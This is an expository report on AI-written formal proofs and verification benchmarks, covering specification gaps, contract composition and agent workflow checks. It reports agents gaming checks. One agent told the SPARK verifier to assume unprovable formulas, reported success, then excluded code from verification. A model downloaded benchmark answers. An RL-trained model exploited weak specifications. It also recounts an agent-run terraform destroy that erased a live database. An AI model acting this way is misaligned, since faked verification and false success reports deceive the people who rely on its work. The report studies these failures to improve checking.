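*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a trade-off between languages such as Dafny, which automate more of the proof but limit what it can express, and proof assistants, which allow a wider range of reasoning but require more writing. Tan reports that published verification projects often contain three to ten lines of proof for every line of code.

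### What a proof still relies on

Even after a verifier or kernel accepts a proof, its user still has to trust several things:

- the specification, which may not say what the user wanted
- any assumptions in the proof, which the verifier accepts without checking
- the verifier or kernel itself
- the compiler and the runtime, the supporting code that a program needs while it runs
- unverified code around the proved part, such as code that reads files or uses the network

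Problems with all five came to light in 2026. Some concerned lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, tried to break lean-zip. The post removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know about the proofs, then had Claude attack the code with fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs and check for crashes.

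In 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory error in lean-zip's own code. They did find two faults that the proofs didn't cover:

- **The archive parser:** No theorem covered the code that reads ZIP files. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.
- **Lean's runtime:** To store `n` bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + `n`. For the largest 64-bit number, this total wraps around to 23, so the program could write past the end of a tiny block of memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. Lean's release notes of 14 April 2026 list a fix.

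This is good evidence that lean-zip's code is memory-safe, but the proofs may not be the only reason, since Lean already prevents many memory errors. The fuzzing also tested mainly for crashes, not for wrong output. The theorem about decompression only partly rules out wrong output. It would also hold if compression and decompression both returned their input unchanged, so on its own it doesn't show that the compressed data is smaller or that other programs can read it.

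Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny false proof that Lean accepted because its compiler and its logic disagreed. An option called `native_decide` lets a proof use the result of compiled code. For one function that cuts a piece out of a text, the logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. Using `native_decide` means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel, and the kernel was not at fault. Users can detect a proof's reliance on the compiler by having Lean list the proof's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

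According to Lean's release notes of July 2026, the kernel also had a fault, which a malicious program could use to get a proof of any statement accepted. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this fault, but it had recently had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects better against accidents than against someone trying to get a false proof past both.

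*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports faults in specifications. At the security company secunet, Philipp supervised agents that wrote most of a 77,700-line collection of security software in SPARK, a language with its own verifier. The verifier proved all 49,280 resulting formulas, but the collection still contained faults.

One mistake was in the code for SSH, a protocol for connecting securely to other computers. SSH derives each encryption key from several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the code with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. No specification included the order, so none of the formulas could reveal the mistake. In another module, an encoder was correct only for the smallest of several key sizes. It passed the official tests for that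 size, and only the tests for larger sizes exposed the fault.

For most of the collection, the agents proved only that the code would not fail with errors such as overflows or reads outside an array. They proved full correctness for just a few components, such as one encryption algorithm and some hash functions, whose mathematics is simple enough to describe.

An agent also got around the verifier by having it assume some formulas that the agent could not prove, and then reported success. Philipp noticed and added a rule against this, but the agent then excluded pieces of code from verification. Banning all exclusions wouldn't work, because the verifier can't handle some code, such as code that uses the network. Someone therefore has to read the list of assumptions and exclusions before relying on a proof.

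### How much models can prove

In *DafnyBench*, an early measurement, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) deleted the invariants and other hints for the verifier from 782 working Dafny programs and asked models to restore them. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of the programs with up to ten attempts each. But 27% of the programs needed no hints. If Claude 3 Opus succeeded on all of those, it solved about 56% of the others.

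Later studies used other tools and tasks. Fan and colleagues used VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manage memory directly. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) took tasks from eight Rust projects, including an operating system and a storage system, that experts had verified with Verus. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) gave Claude Code lemmas (smaller theorems that support larger ones) from Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once.

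*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's EasyProver, the most recent of these systems. EasyProver lets a model pass parts of a Lean proof to other agents, and the hardest proofs used more than 300. Its tests included VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks.

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues | Restore hints in 782 Dafny programs | 68% with the best model |
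| Fan and colleagues | Add what VeriFast needs to verify 303 C functions | 31.4% of the generated functions verified |
| Yang and colleagues | Write proofs for 849 functions and lemmas in Verus | 81% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the original study; 94% with Opus 4.5, added later |
| Kan and colleagues | Prove 4,257 lemmas in Coq | 100% with Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Prove or refute 189 statements about programs in Lean | 100% with Claude Fable 5 |

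The percentages don't form a single trend, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how much help the model gets. VeriFast's 31.4% is lower than the 2024 result, but VeriFast users have to describe which parts of memory a function may use. Fan and colleagues examined 50 failed functions and found that 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of such verifiers, not from faulty logic in general.

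In the Verus tasks, models could use helper lemma statements that experts had chosen. When Yang and colleagues removed the statements from the 460 tasks that had them, Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92% to 87%. Without these statements, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks in the hardest project, at an average cost of $96 per task.

In *SEVERUS*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed more and more of the original proofs from six Verus projects. With none of the original lemmas and a limit of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol could prove 52 of 60 targets. But the eight it failed on were among the longest and contained most of the intermediate tasks. It could reliably solve only 35% of the targets and intermediate tasks combined. The researchers discarded an earlier run because GPT-6 Sol had downloaded the original proofs in 11 attempts, and they cut off its internet access before trying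 again.

The Coq result may also depend partly on memory, since the Iris proofs are public and could have been in the model's training data. Claude Code had up to 30 attempts at each lemma, and experts had already written the statements. Even so, the improvement is large. Claude Code proved all 318 theorems in another Coq library, where earlier systems had proved barely one in eight.

EasyProver's 100% is the share of tasks it "resolved", meaning that it proved either the statement or its opposite. A proof of the opposite shows that the program does not meet the specification, perhaps because the specification is wrong. An earlier system from the company Harmonic proved 160 of the VERINA statements and resolved 183, so at least 23 of the statements are false. EasyProver's result therefore doesn't show that all 189 programs are correct. The best result reported in the 2025 study that introduced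 VERINA was 4.9%, but that figure counts only proofs of the statements themselves.

Ganguly and colleagues also built a harder test, in which a model writes Rust programs and the system translates them into Lean. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about these programs, given 30 minutes for each. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts. Some of the unresolved statements may be false, so its success rate on true statements could be higher.

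### Verified programs with almost nothing to prove

A high success rate means little if the specifications demand nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three properties that people often combine in the word "verified":

- **Verifier acceptance:** the verifier accepts the program.
- **Specification binding:** the program's postcondition refers to the specification written for the task.
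- **Semantic fidelity:** the specification captures what the user wanted.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a separate file defines a condition called `MaxCorrect`. If the function has no postcondition, `MaxCorrect` has no effect, and the verifier can accept the function whatever number it returns. If the postcondition does refer to `MaxCorrect`, but `MaxCorrect` only requires a result of at least 0, a function that always returns 0 will pass, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

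To measure binding, Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. The model wrote ten programs for each task in three collections:

| Measure | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
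| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For about nine in ten accepted programs, Dafny had therefore proved only basic properties, such as that the program ends, and nothing general about its results. The likely reason is that the example in the earlier system's prompt has no postcondition. It contains tests instead, and Dafny assumes during verification that these pass. The figures reflect that prompt more than Opus 4.7's ability.

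The 1.9% also understates how many programs had a useful specification. The check rejects a good postcondition written directly in the program without referring to the separate specification, though it also accepts a meaningless condition that has a name. The 5.3% is easier to interpret, because a program without a postcondition specifies nothing about its result. Most of the HumanEval programs still worked. The collection's ordinary tests, which 92.6% passed, were much better evidence of this than Dafny's 99.1%.

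Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every postcondition to refer to the specification. On one collection of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could mistakes in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

On the second collection, 1,316 programs passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. The researchers checked the specifications of these programs, partly by running the postconditions on right and wrong results, as Lahiri did for Dafny. Only 535 programs (41%) had specifications that passed. A correct program can therefore come with a specification that doesn't match the task, and that specification might also accept a wrong program.

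Training can make a model more likely to exploit weak specifications. Tan rewarded a model during training when the Dafny verifier accepted its programs, and the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But the model had partly learned to exploit such specifications instead of solving the tasks. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several rounds, the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

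### Whether proof can be the main safeguard

Proof is useful because people can't closely read all the code that models generate, and a model that reviews it may share the mistakes of the model that wrote it. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. Proof also helps with security, because an attacker needs only one input that the code mishandles, and a proof can rule out a whole kind of fault. Metz, a New York Times reporter, writes that leading AI systems can now find and exploit flaws very quickly.

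The main objection used to be the effort required, which is falling. An agent needed about six hours of supervision to verify one of Philipp's encryption modules, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. This is only one comparison, and both proofs covered only run-time errors. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, told Metz that the methods behind recent mathematical proofs can also verify software. Barrett co-founded a company that builds such tools, so he has a financial interest in the claim.

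Metz also reports the main counterargument, that software is much messier than mathematics. Somebody has to specify how an application should behave before a model can prove anything about it, and designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people use it. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove this work and may add to it, because someone has to read more specifications. In the Verus tasks, a function came with an average of 498 lines of specification, including the definitions it relied on, and in the hardest project the average was 2,037.

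Some requirements also can't be proved this way. A proof that an encryption function returns the right result does not show that its running time won't reveal the key, so Philipp used separate timing tests. He also found no way to prove that a program's windows look good and move smoothly.

A proof about a shell script must also describe the script's environment. A full proof of the log-archiving script would need contracts for `find`, `xargs`, `tar` and `rm`, including the limit on the length of a command. It would also have to assume that no other program changes the files while the script runs. If any of these contracts or assumptions is wrong, the script may lose files even if the proof is valid.

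The disagreement is mostly about how much software has a specification that is simpler than the code and comes from an independent source. Compression and encryption software often does, because published standards define what the code must do. A shop's website usually doesn't, and its rules may change every month. Even where a full specification is impractical, a narrow one can be useful. For the log-archiving script, it could be "never delete a file unless the finished archive contains a copy". Anyone can read that sentence. A proof that the script obeys it, based on an accurate description of `xargs` and `tar`, would have prevented the loss of the 4,300 files.

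## Whether small components make checking easier

The longer a program is, the harder it is to test or prove correct as a whole. Programmers therefore build large programs from small components, give each one a contract, and check them one at a time. This can save a lot of work, but it can miss faults that appear only when the components run together.

### How contracts fit together

Suppose a program needs the middle value in a list of numbers. One component sorts the list, and another returns the item in the middle. The second works only if the list is sorted, which is its precondition. The first is supposed to return a sorted list, so the two seem compatible.

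The general rule involves four conditions. Component f takes P to Q if Q holds after f has run whenever P held before. Component g takes R to S in the same way. If Q implies R, meaning that R is true whenever Q is, then running f followed by g takes P to S. The reasoning has three steps:

1. P holds at the start and f meets its contract, so Q holds when f finishes.
2. Q implies R, so g's precondition holds when g starts.
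3. g meets its contract, so S holds at the end.

The interface check, that Q implies R, doesn't require reading either component's code. Similarly, when one method calls another, Dafny uses the called method's contract, not its code.

In the example, the interface check exposes a fault. The second component also needs at least one number, because an empty list has no middle item, but sorting an empty list gives an empty list. The programmer can fix this by requiring a non-empty list at the start and specifying that the sorting component must keep every item.

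Suppose a program has five stages and each has to handle ten cases, such as an empty file or a name with a space. If any case in one stage can occur with any case in the others, there are 10^5 = 100,000 combinations to check. With contracts, there are instead 5 × 10 = 50 local checks and four interface checks. A sixth stage would add only 11 checks, but it would raise the number of combinations to a million.

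The actual saving is somewhat smaller than these numbers indicate. Many of the 100,000 combinations may be impossible in practice, and an interface check is more work than a single test because it has to show that R follows from every result that Q allows. The saving also depends on the contracts mentioning everything about one component that can affect another.

### Correct parts that fail together

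Suppose a file records visits to a website, each line starts with the visitor's name, and someone asks a model to count the different visitors. The model writes this:

```sh
cut -d ' ' -f 1 visits.txt | uniq | wc -l
```

`cut` extracts the names, `uniq` removes any line identical to the one just before it, and `wc -l` counts the lines that are left. If a visits, then b, then a again, `uniq` removes nothing, so the command prints 3 instead of 2.

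All three commands did what their manuals describe. The mistake was relying on a loose contract for `uniq`, "removes duplicate lines". A more accurate contract has the precondition that equal lines are adjacent and the postcondition that each distinct line appears once. `cut` keeps lines in their original order, so its postcondition doesn't imply this precondition. Putting `sort` before `uniq` fixes the fault because sorting makes equal lines adjacent, turning a, b, a into a, a, b.

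Testing `uniq` on the lines a, a, b would not have revealed the problem. The repair also loses the order of the visits. If the visits are b, a, b, `sort | uniq` prints a before b. That doesn't matter for a count, but it would matter if a later component needed the visitors in order of first visit.

Contracts often leave out ordering, along with several other things that components can affect:

| What the contracts omit | How two correct components can fail together |
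|---|---|
| Shared files | Both components save their results as `/tmp/result.txt`, so the second overwrites the first |
| Ordering | One component lists backups from newest to oldest. The next keeps the last three and deletes the rest, because it expects the newest at the end |
| Encoding | One component writes text as UTF-8 and the next reads it as Latin-1, so "José" becomes "JosÃ©" |
| Timing | One component finds a file, and another program deletes it before the next component opens it |
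| Partial failure | A download stops halfway, and the next component processes half a customer list as if it were complete |

SaSh can detect some overwritten files because its contracts include each command's effects on files. A contract for an ordinary function usually covers only its inputs and its result. Adding everything in the table to that contract would make the function safer to combine with others, but the contract would be longer and harder to read.

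### Splitting one program between two agents

Components can also fail to fit together because nobody settled a decision that affects them all. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) studied this with 51 Python classes. A class combines data with methods, which are functions that use the data. Two agents each wrote half of a class's methods without seeing the other's work, and a program joined the halves. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

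| What the specification contained | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

In a typical failure, one agent stored records in a list while the other expected a dictionary, which stores each record under a key. Unlike the simplified descriptions, the full ones name the data structure, which helps the agents agree.

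The experiment was designed to make such conflicts likely. One agent was told to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries, and neither could see the code that sets up the class's data, although the single agent could. The results therefore show that a program can break when agents don't make a shared decision, but not how often this happens when agents can read each other's files. Chacón Sartori attributes 16 percentage points of the gap to dividing the work and 11 to hiding the setup code.

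In a second experiment, another agent merged two halves of a class that had been written from only the names and inputs. With the full specification, the merging agent reached 88.9%, about the same as a single agent. Giving it a list of the conflicts instead made no difference. The agent may have rewritten much of the class, so the result doesn't prove that the original halves were easy to reconcile.

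An automatic check for conflicts was also less effective than it appeared. With the least detailed specification, 97% of the classes it flagged failed most of their tests, but so did more than half of all the classes. Across all four levels of detail, the check missed 37% of the failures.

Larger systems have similar problems. *E2Edev* (2025) evaluates models on whole software projects, and its human evaluators examined 360 of them. The paper reports that code often became less consistent when several agents shared the work. In MetaGPT, which gives agents roles such as architect and engineer, 44% of failures came from inconsistent code, including missing files and syntax errors. Splitting the work was probably not the only cause, because the coding agent's instructions about tools were more than ten times as long as its instructions about coding. Systems that gave the coding agent only the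 requirements and analysis for its own task produced more stable code.

### Restoring the contracts in a chain of functions

*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write contracts that fit together. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, contains 300 Dafny programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which one function's output is the next one's input. The researchers removed the contracts and asked 13 models to restore them so that Dafny would accept the whole program.

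One of the functions adds up the digits of a number. Part of its contract is:

```dafny
method digitSum(n: int) returns (sum: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures sum >= 0
```

Suppose the next function requires a number that isn't negative. If a model leaves out the `ensures` line, the contract is still true, and Dafny accepts `digitSum` on its own. But Dafny doesn't use the code of `digitSum` when it checks the rest of the chain, so it can't prove that the sum is never negative, and it rejects the program.

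With eight attempts per program (pass@8), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and succeeded on 7% of the programs. Nine of the 13 models scored below 1%. The paper gives an average of 3.7%, but the results in its table average 1.3%. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It adds 100 programs whose functions don't form a simple chain. In that version, the best pass@8 on the chains is 2%.

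In 2025 the researchers also analysed 900 failures and found three main types:

- **Specification fragility (39.2%):** A contract is too weak or too strong for the functions around it, as in the `digitSum` example.
- **Implementation–proof misalignment (21.7%):** The annotations contradict the code or each other. One model wrote `assert 0 >= 1`, which can never be true.
- **Reasoning instability (14.1%):** The argument breaks down over several steps. For example, a loop invariant holds at first but not after every pass.

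The remaining 25% were syntax errors, timeouts and other problems. Specification fragility is the type of mistake most closely tied to combining functions. Models can make the other two types in a program with a single function.

### Why the drop is not due to composition alone

Xu and colleagues compare these results with success rates of 58% and 68% on two older benchmarks, which they describe as single-function. They attribute the difference to composition, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

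DafnyCOMP's programs need far more annotation than those in the older benchmark DafnyBench. The median DafnyCOMP program has seven loop invariants and four assertions, while DafnyBench programs have an average of two annotations. DafnyCOMP also uses functions with many branches, selected from roughly the most complex 30% of its source collection. Models also have to write the contracts for DafnyCOMP's programs, which DafnyBench provides for its own.

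It's also unclear how much the models had to restore. The 2025 paper describes removing only the contracts, but the example on the project page for *Local Success Does Not Compose* is missing the loop invariants too. DafnyBench also isn't strictly a collection of single functions. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reused its programs and had to split the larger files because they contained several methods.

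Even without interface problems, a model is less likely to get several functions all right than to get one right. If it has a 53% chance of specifying each function correctly, and the chances are independent, it will specify all three functions in a chain correctly only 15% of the time (0.53³). To measure the effect of composition, researchers would need to test the same functions both separately and in chains.

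*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), a study with several of the same authors, came close to such a comparison. GPT-4o did well on DafnyBench but almost never succeeded on the study's new programs, including small problems that usually need only one or two functions. GPT-4o may have seen DafnyBench's programs in training, which suggests that much of the drop could come from the new programs being unfamiliar.

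Xu and colleagues concluded that the failures point to a limit in the architecture of current models, but the training results in *Re:Form* are evidence against this. Yan and colleagues trained a small model of the same general kind, using feedback from the verifier. It succeeded on 14.0% of 300 DafnyCOMP programs at the first attempt, up from 8.3% before the feedback stage. The Claude model that had produced the training data succeeded on 2.7%. Training can therefore improve the success rate, although it is still low.

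When the reward depended only on syntax and whether Dafny accepted the output, the small model learned to write weak contracts. Yan and colleagues therefore also rewarded contracts at least as strong as a reference, meaning that the precondition allowed every input the reference allowed and the postcondition guaranteed at least as much. Such contracts are also easier to combine, because each component requires less from the one before it and guarantees more to the one after it.

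The way Xu and colleagues built their benchmark is good evidence for working in small parts. Translating a whole program from Python into Dafny at once succeeded less than 5% of the time. So they had Claude Sonnet 4 translate each program in fragments, with the complete Python program as a guide so that the fragments would fit together. They verified each fragment immediately, then reassembled the fragments step by step, with up to ten rounds of corrections. This worked for 564 of 1,200 programs (47%), but in trials with more complicated patterns of calls than a chain, fewer than 8% succeeded.

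This process produced all 300 test programs. Yet when Claude Sonnet 4 had to restore their contracts without the fragments and corrections, it succeeded on only 3.3% of the programs with eight attempts. The same model could therefore produce contracts that fit together, but it needed to check them along the way.

### Verifying whole projects

Newer systems do much better on the older benchmark, DafnyBench. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a 92.7% success rate on it. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on entire projects, which is a better guide to whether models can combine components.

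Vero consists of 43 projects in Lean, based on real software written in Python, Dafny, Verus and Coq. The projects have 2,705 specifications in total, which the researchers reviewed by hand. An agent has 90 minutes to write the code for a project's functions and prove every specification. In a version that seems easier, the agent is given the code and only writes the proofs.

One example project is a small bank. A specification states that if an account doesn't exist yet, its balance is 0 immediately after someone creates it. This involves three functions: one that checks whether an account exists, one that creates it and one that reads its balance. Looking at only one of these functions isn't enough to prove that the code meets the specification.

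| Model | Projects completed, writing code and proofs | Projects completed, writing only proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, very high effort | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, very high effort | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

For ten projects, no model succeeded in either version. The Claude models were often still writing proofs when the time ran out, so their lower scores partly reflect the time limit.

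GPT-5.5 at very high effort proved 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, but it completed only 63% of the projects. Projects have 63 specifications on average, so if each had an independent 87.3% chance of being proved, GPT-5.5 would complete a project of that size about once in 5,000 attempts. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain projects. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a project typically depend on the same few missing invariants.

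The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is organising the whole project, since GPT-5.5 is good at individual proofs. In 80 of the 82 runs that completed a project, the agent had proved a smaller theorem and used it for at least two specifications. These helper theorems made up about three quarters of a typical completed proof. In the other runs with code and proofs, the agent succeeded on 84% of the specifications that needed no helpers, but on only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

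Among specifications from the same project, those that called one function repeatedly failed about 12 percentage points more often, and those that used a definition supplied with the project failed about 15 points more often. Mentioning several functions or another module made little difference by itself. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models fail because of the boundaries between components.

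Letting agents write the code themselves had mixed effects. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original code. But in 17 cases, an agent completed a project when given the code and failed when it had to write the code too. The reverse happened in 13 cases.

Given Vero's results, DafnyCOMP's broadest claim, that models cannot reason across functions, no longer holds. An agent with tools and feedback can now verify many projects much larger than a chain of five functions. But Vero supplies the specifications, whereas models in DafnyCOMP have to write them. Vero's agents do have to invent helper theorems, which is a related skill, but Vero doesn't test whether they can decide what each component should guarantee. It also excludes most programs that do several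 things at once, where timing matters most.

### Whether modular code helps models

Modular code consists of separate functions that each do part of the work. Programmers usually find it easier to understand and reuse, but models don't necessarily benefit from it.

In *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, Kang, Seo and Kim (2024) tested whether modular examples help a model write correct programs. To measure modularity, they counted the independent paths through a program and assumed that a function should contain about five. A program with 15 paths should therefore have three functions, and it would score 2/3 if it had only two.

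An earlier study had found that modular examples help, but it had used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the examples. The rewriting could have improved them in other ways. Kang and colleagues therefore had people put the functions' code back into the main program, leaving everything else as similar as possible. They placed two examples in each prompt and measured how often models solved programming-contest problems at the first attempt:

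| Model | With modular examples | With the same examples made non-modular |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.3% | 14.4% |

On a second set of problems, modular examples worked slightly better. Overall, Kang and colleagues found no clear benefit from modularity, and one analysis found a weak negative relationship. The models are old, and the study tested only the effect of modular code in prompts and training data, not whether modular output is easier to check. It therefore gives no reason to stop asking models for small functions.

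Other methods have the model itself work in parts. *MoT* (2025) prompts a model to organise its reasoning into a hierarchy of modules before it writes the code. This gave better results than other prompting methods in tests with two models and eight benchmarks. The paper leaves open how to avoid splitting a task too much. *SkillForge* (2026) builds Dafny programs from smaller pieces, using the verifier during the process. Its test programs are mostly small exercises, so success on them may not carry over to projects like those in Vero.

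*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have models carry out research on their own. It reports that dividing the coding into modular tasks stopped errors from spreading to later steps. One such division separated writing code from running it, which allowed checks in between. This finding comes from practical experience, without a measured comparison.

### People reviewing small parts

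A short function with a clear contract should be easier to review than a long one, because the reviewer has less to remember. But when code is split into small functions, the reviewer also has to look up more of them to understand what the program does. There is much less evidence about how splitting code affects review than about how well models write code.

Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, reviewed 109 papers on qualities such as security and readability, and found that only 1.7% of the papers' coverage concerned modularity. They also held two workshops with a total of 15 participants, including three of the researchers. Participants said that small pieces of generated code were generally acceptable, but that larger and more complex systems were hard to read and maintain. One company divided tasks into smaller steps to deal with this.

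This supports asking models for less at a time, but the workshops only recorded people's experience. They didn't test whether reviewers find more faults in the same program when it is split into small functions. The small pieces may also have been better simply because the tasks were easier.

Dividing a task can also let reviewers step in before a mistake reaches the final result. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, the models produced charts separately from the paper, so people could remove unhelpful ones before adding the rest.

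### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Splitting a component makes checking easier when it separates choices whose combinations would otherwise each need a check. Suppose a component reads five file types, each in two compression formats, so there are ten combinations. Splitting it into one component that decompresses the file and another that reads it leaves 2 + 5 = 7 local checks and one interface check. But if a component handles ten unrelated file types, dividing them between two components still leaves ten cases and adds at least one interface to check.

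A useful component also has a contract that is much simpler than its code. A sorting function may be long, but its users only need to know that it returns the same numbers in sorted order. If explaining what a component does takes as long as reading its code, checking the contract saves little time.

Splitting code into small components makes checking harder when many of them can change the same files or data. A chain of 20 components has 19 interfaces, but if any component can affect any other, there are 190 pairs to consider. In that case, reducing what the components share helps more than making them smaller. Decisions that affect several components, such as how to store records, need to be in the specification before different agents start work.

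Some requirements apply to the program as a whole. For example, a transfer between two bank accounts should leave the total unchanged. Even if the component that withdraws the money and the one that deposits it are both correct, the total will be wrong if the program stops between the withdrawal and the deposit. Somebody has to state such a requirement and check it for the whole program.

The log-archiving script shows what contracts can contribute. It could consist of three components:

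| Component | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| List | The log folder is readable | The list names every old log file |
| Archive | Every file on the list exists | The archive contains a copy of every file on the list |
| Delete | The archive contains a copy of every file on the list | No file on the list remains in the log folder |

The original script breaks these contracts in two places. With 5,000 files, the archive component fails its postcondition because `tar` overwrites the archive it has already written. The interface before the deletion is also wrong. The script runs `find` again and deletes the files on the new list, but the archive's postcondition covers only the old list.

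Writing the contracts makes both faults easier to find, but it doesn't find them automatically. The contracts also allow the script to overwrite last month's archive, because none of them requires existing archives to stay unchanged.

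## Checking a multi-step workflow while it runs

A person can write contracts for the log-archiving script before it runs because the whole script already exists. A coding agent often works without a full script, choosing each command after reading the output of the last one. In that case nobody can analyse the full sequence beforehand, so the checks have to happen between commands.

### How errors accumulate

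Suppose a workflow has 50 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent. If a single failure ruins the result, the chance that the workflow succeeds is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of failures, and the agent always repairs what the check catches. The chance that a step leaves a fault falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the 50-step workflow succeeds about 95% of the time (0.999^50).

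| Steps | Success without checks | Success with checks and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

False alarms accumulate too. If the check wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, about 39% of 50-step runs will have at least one false alarm.

Real workflows differ from this calculation. Many errors aren't fatal. For example, a mistyped command often just produces an error message, and the agent tries again. Failures also tend to cluster in certain runs. If half of all runs are on a machine where each step fails 2% of the time, and the other half are on a machine where nothing fails, the average failure rate is still 1% per step, but 68% of 50-step runs succeed.

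A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. From a review of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, the paper estimates that agents repeating their earlier mistakes account for roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). It cautions that judging whether a single step was right is often subjective. Self-conditioning makes the 95% figure too optimistic, because a repaired mistake usually stays in the conversation and can influence the next step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a remedy in which each sub-task gets its own limited history, so that an error in one doesn't affect unrelated decisions in another.

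The figure of 90% can also mislead, because a check usually catches some kinds of fault every time and never catches others. A check that looks only at exit codes, for example, will miss every overwritten archive.

Checking only at the end makes the cause of a failure harder to find, though it takes less work. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the steps of an agent's run. On the longest quarter of the runs, their accuracy at finding the first error dropped more than their accuracy at judging single steps. Gemini with extended reasoning, however, remained fairly stable.

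### How an agent deleted a live database

Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, gives a first-hand account of such a failure in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, which keeps a state file, a record of the servers, databases and other resources it manages. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything in that record. The deletion happened as follows:

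1. On a new laptop, Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the Terraform project that ran his course platform. Claude recommended a separate project, but he declined in order to save money.
2. He believed the state file was in online storage, but it was on his old computer. Terraform therefore started with an empty record and planned to create about 100 resources instead of the five or six he expected. He had switched off permission prompts, so Claude was already creating them when he stopped it.
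3. He told Claude to delete only the new resources, leave the live platform alone and show him the list first. Claude began deleting them one by one.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new laptop in a zip archive. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice. Terraform's record now described the live platform.
5. Claude suggested running `terraform destroy` instead of deleting the resources individually. Grigorev agreed, because he thought the record still contained only the new ones. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups.

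Amazon, which hosted the database, still had a hidden copy and took about a day to make it available to him.

The first failure was the missing state file in step 2. It caused no error message, because an empty record is normal for a new project. By step 5 the record was no longer empty, so a command that would have been harmless a few minutes earlier was now destructive. Grigorev's approval was reasonable for the state he had in mind, but nobody checked whether that matched the actual state.

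`terraform plan -destroy` would have listed the deletions beforehand. The names alone might not have worried him, because Terraform had been recreating the same platform from the same files. A reliable check would have compared each resource's unique identifier with the list of new resources from step 3.

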